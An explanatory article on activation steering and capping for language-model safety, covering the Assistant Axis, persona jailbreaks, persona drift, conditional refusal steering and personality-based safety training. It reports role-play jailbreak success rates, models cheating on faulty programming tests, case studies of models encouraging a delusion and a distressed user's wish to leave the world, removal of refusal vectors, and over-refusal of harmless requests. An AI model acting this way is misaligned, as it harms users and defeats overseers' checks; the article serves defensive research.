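$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.029 \times 0.971}{380}} \approx 0.0086$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 4.6%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for rare events, gives 1.6% to 5.1%, so the bank can't tell whether the assistant would fail on about 16 or 51 of every 1,000 similar requests. A test of this size easily detects a jump to 81.8%, but it can't distinguish the cooperator prompt's 3.7% from the neutral persona's 3.3%.

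The uncertainty is greater within each area. If none of 50 requests about violence gets an unsafe answer, the true rate could still be almost 6%. Halving the width of the overall interval would take about four times as many requests, or roughly 1,500. The requests need to be different, because sending the same 380 three times adds little when the model answers nearly the same way each time.

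## Can steering make a deployed model safer?

Steering has made several open-weight models safer in tests, although many attacks still succeeded. Li and Kasneci's repairs to steering vectors mainly removed harm the vectors had caused. A provider could also steer a model purely for safety by keeping it close to its default Assistant persona.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space that separates a model's default persona from the other characters it can play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

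### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to create 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and to write five system prompts for each. They asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, including one about people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role.

GPT-4.1-mini labeled each answer as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped the answers that didn't play the role and averaged the activations of the rest, separately for full and partial role-play. One role could therefore produce two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

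PCA then found the direction along which the vectors differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant almost at the consultant end. The order of the roles along it was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92.

To get the Assistant Axis itself, they used a simple difference of averages:

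$$a = \mu_{\text{Assistant}} - \mu_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model responds as itself to the same questions, and $\mu_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of the vectors for full role-play. The difference between them was close to the PCA direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference because PCA's main direction might represent something else in another model.

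Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to drop their own identity when given a role. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the Assistant end, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

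Steering towards the Assistant end made the models safer. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks that told a model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, these succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Steering significantly reduced harmful answers, and the steered models usually gave harmless advice rather than refusing. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist, it suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

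Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, the models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive work such as therapy or consulting and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training may therefore build the Assistant partly from helpful human characters in the original training text.

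### Conversations that cause drift

To find out when models leave the default persona on their own, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They measured where each reply lay on the axis by projecting its activations onto it. All three models being tested stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

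The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant end. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away from it.

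This kind of drift can be partly reversed without steering. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it consistently answered unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's range. In half of the runs, it then refused to answer a question about getting a fake passport.

### Does distance from the Assistant predict harm?

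Lu and colleagues tested this by combining the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, then asking 440 harmful questions after each one. The further the opening reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Opening replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

Squaring those correlations shows that position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model plays. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers, so distance is a warning sign that can't distinguish a dangerous character from a harmless one.

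The correlation also doesn't show that distance causes harmful answers. The instruction to play a demon was still in the conversation when the harmful question was asked, so it could have caused both the distance and the answer. The steering experiments are better evidence of causation because they changed the activations and left the prompt alone.

This experiment also did not test natural drift, because every role came from a prompt. The evidence that drift leads to harm in ordinary conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mind, and Qwen encouraged the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

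### How activation capping works

Activation capping sets a minimum position on the axis and changes only activations below it, instead of pushing every token equally:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the activation's projection onto the axis and $\tau$ is the minimum projection allowed. The method sets a floor, despite its name.

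If the floor is 3, an activation with a projection of 1 gives min(1 − 3, 0) = −2, and subtracting −2 times the vector raises the projection to 3. An activation with a projection of 4 gives min(4 − 3, 0) = 0, so its projection stays at 4. Ordinary steering at strength 2 would have raised both projections by 2, to 3 and 6.

Capping acts only along the axis. If an angel and a demon differ mainly in other directions, capping pulls both towards the Assistant but leaves most of the difference between them in place.

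The researchers set the floor using projections from 912,000 sample answers. The 25th percentile gave the best balance of safety and ability, and was close to the average position of the default Assistant. Some ordinary answers must lie below that average, so capping also alters some activations in conversations where nothing is wrong.

Capping had to act on several layers at once to have a useful effect. The capped layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

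### What capping achieved

Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in relative terms. If the attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping, they would still succeed roughly 26% to 35% of the time with it.

Lu and colleagues found that capping hardly changed the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. However, they had picked the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test, so the results on new tests could be somewhat worse. They also compared capping only with no intervention, so it is unclear whether a prompt such as the "Safety Monitor" persona that Hu and colleagues tested would have worked as well.

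Capping also helped when they replayed the case studies with the same user messages. Qwen's replies no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama's identified the user as being in serious distress. Real users might have responded differently to the capped replies, so a replay can't show how the conversation would have gone. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a public demo, lets anyone chat with the default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side.

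Other forms of steering can reduce a model's abilities more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three methods of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion. The best method kept MMLU scores within about 3 points of the unsteered model's. The worst lowered scores on all three ability tests at the strengths chosen for use, and scores collapsed at higher strengths.

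### Tests by other researchers

The axis itself replicates well. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it for Qwen3-32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

They then built an axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and it was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so random variation explains little of the gap between Swahili and English. The prompts were machine translations that no person had checked, which might explain some of the gap.

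This is a serious problem for capping, because the model's average default activation fell below the floor set for English in all 30 languages. A provider using that floor would alter the Assistant's activations far more in Swahili than in English, even in ordinary conversations with no attack. Yoo and colleagues measured the activations but didn't run the capped model, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

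They did test ordinary steering, against a role-play jailbreak in nine languages. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. At high strength, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis. A provider may therefore be able to use one axis for every language, but would probably need a separate floor for each.

Capping also works on other directions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used it to stop Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on programming tasks. The tests were deliberately faulty, so the model could pass them only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code.

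Their main vector contrasted sentences in which the model decided to cheat with sentences in which it declined. The two kinds of sentence had something in common, because both tended to come when the model was about to finish the task, so the researchers subtracted one direction from the other to remove the shared part. They then set a ceiling instead of a floor:

$$h' = h - \max(0, \langle h, v \rangle - \tau)\, v$$

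A ceiling of 3 lowers a projection of 4 to 3 and leaves a projection of 1 unchanged. A ceiling suits a behaviour that builds up suddenly, and the projections did fluctuate sharply just before the model cheated.

Meek and colleagues report that their methods significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of ability. Putting written principles against cheating in the prompt also worked well. The researchers expect such prompts to become less effective over long sessions, which would give steering an advantage. Assigned personas fade in long conversations, but rules against cheating might last longer than a character's manner of speaking.

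### Would capping spoil role-play?

A novelist who asks for a murderer's monologue wants the model to leave its default persona, and capping doesn't entirely prevent that. The capped Qwen still agreed to play the information broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused when the user asked for illegal help.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from one conversation, and none of the four ability tests covered fiction or role-play. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so capping would probably affect the replies to them and could make a villain less menacing even in a harmless story.

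The effect may depend on the kind of fiction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared models playing a character in conversation with models writing a story. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a set of internal features linked to the Assistant was active on average 74% of the time in ordinary answers and 56% in role-play. The Assistant's own traits and identity features were absent from stories. If the Assistant Axis follows the same pattern, capping would interfere more with story writing than with role-play.

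A provider could turn capping off for a creative writing product, but attackers often present harmful requests as role-play, so turning it off would remove the protection where persona jailbreaks are most likely.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Conditional steering uses one vector to decide whether to intervene and another to change the behaviour. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built the first from 4,050 harmful requests and an equal number of harmless ones. They built the second from answers that began with a refusal or with agreement. In simplified form:

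$$h' = h + f(h) \cdot \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the refusal vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The function $f(h)$ is 1 if the activation's similarity to the "harmful" direction crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a strength of 2, the software would add twice the refusal vector for a harmful request and nothing for a harmless one. Once the threshold is crossed, the software keeps adding the vector for the rest of the answer.

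The table shows how often three models refused 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests, before and after conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These are large gains, but the models were not very safe to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Lee and colleagues used for comparison, refused 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

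Even a low rate of false triggers can matter in a public product. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. At the rates measured for Qwen 1.5 Chat, conditional steering would make the model refuse about 45 more of those 100, but also about 2,200 more of the 99,900 harmless ones. The harmless test requests were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would probably cause more false triggers.

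The condition that triggers refusal can also be a request's subject. Lee and colleagues made a model refuse everything outside one subject, which a bank might use to keep its assistant to banking. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from others. They also made a model stop refusing chosen kinds of request by subtracting the refusal vector, so the same method can selectively remove protection.

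Role-play attacks are harder to block. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a conditional refusal method that more than halved their success rate, but they still worked 30% of the time. The model would begin to refuse, then shift back towards the harmful answer because of the character described in the conversation. In a version that steered only one layer, the attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when the method only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when it only suppressed the persona, and 17.5% when it did both.

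### Training safety through personality

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) also uses personality to make models safer, but changes the weights through a LoRA adapter.

The training data consists of just 66 statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions harmful requests. In the standard version, the model learns to reject undesirable statements such as "I insult people". During training, an algorithm alters the activations to push the model towards agreeing:

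$$h' = h + \delta, \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon$$

The algorithm searches for the change $\delta$, within the size limit $\epsilon$, that makes the correct answer least likely. Training then adjusts the adapter until the model disagrees despite that change. Unlike steering, which adds a helpful vector each time the model runs, this method adds harmful vectors during training so that the model learns to resist them.

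In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell to almost zero on plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak, with little loss of ability. Two of the attacks had full access to the trained model and could adapt to it. The model also refused 66% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 53%. A similar method trained on harmful requests raised that figure to 99%.

This effect of questionnaire statements is surprising, since models' questionnaire answers predict so little about their behaviour. Merzouk and colleagues think personality and the avoidance of harm share some structure inside the model. Alternatively, the model may mainly have learned to answer no under pressure, because every correct answer in the standard version was a disagreement. The rise in unnecessary refusals would fit this explanation.

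Merzouk and colleagues point out that many attacks on capped models still succeed. But the two methods were tested against different attacks on different models, so the figures don't show which works better. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) takes an approach similar to that of Merzouk and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to adopt a safe role.

### Reversible, but easy to remove

A provider can start steering without a training run and stop at once if customers complain. But steering's speed advantage is limited, because training can also be fast. Lee and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within an hour, while Merzouk and colleagues' training took only minutes on one graphics card. A provider can also detach a trained adapter, unless the adapter has been merged into the model's weights.

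Steering leaves everything the model has learned in place. *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow data. Strengthening directions related to social valence, roughly how good or bad a character is towards others, reduced misaligned behaviour to less than 3%, while removing them raised it above 40%. Vectors from the original model still worked after the harmful fine-tuning, so a provider could prepare them in advance. But the harmful training remains in the weights, and its effects could return as soon as the steering stops. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out.

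Steering can also move a model's activations as intended without restoring its persona. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis, its activations moved back towards the Assistant's normal range, but its answers didn't become assistant-like again. They added a vector at one layer instead of capping activations at several, so they didn't test capping. Their result still shows that a provider who monitored only the projection of activations onto the axis could believe the persona had recovered when it hadn't. The provider would have to check the model's answers in every language it serves.
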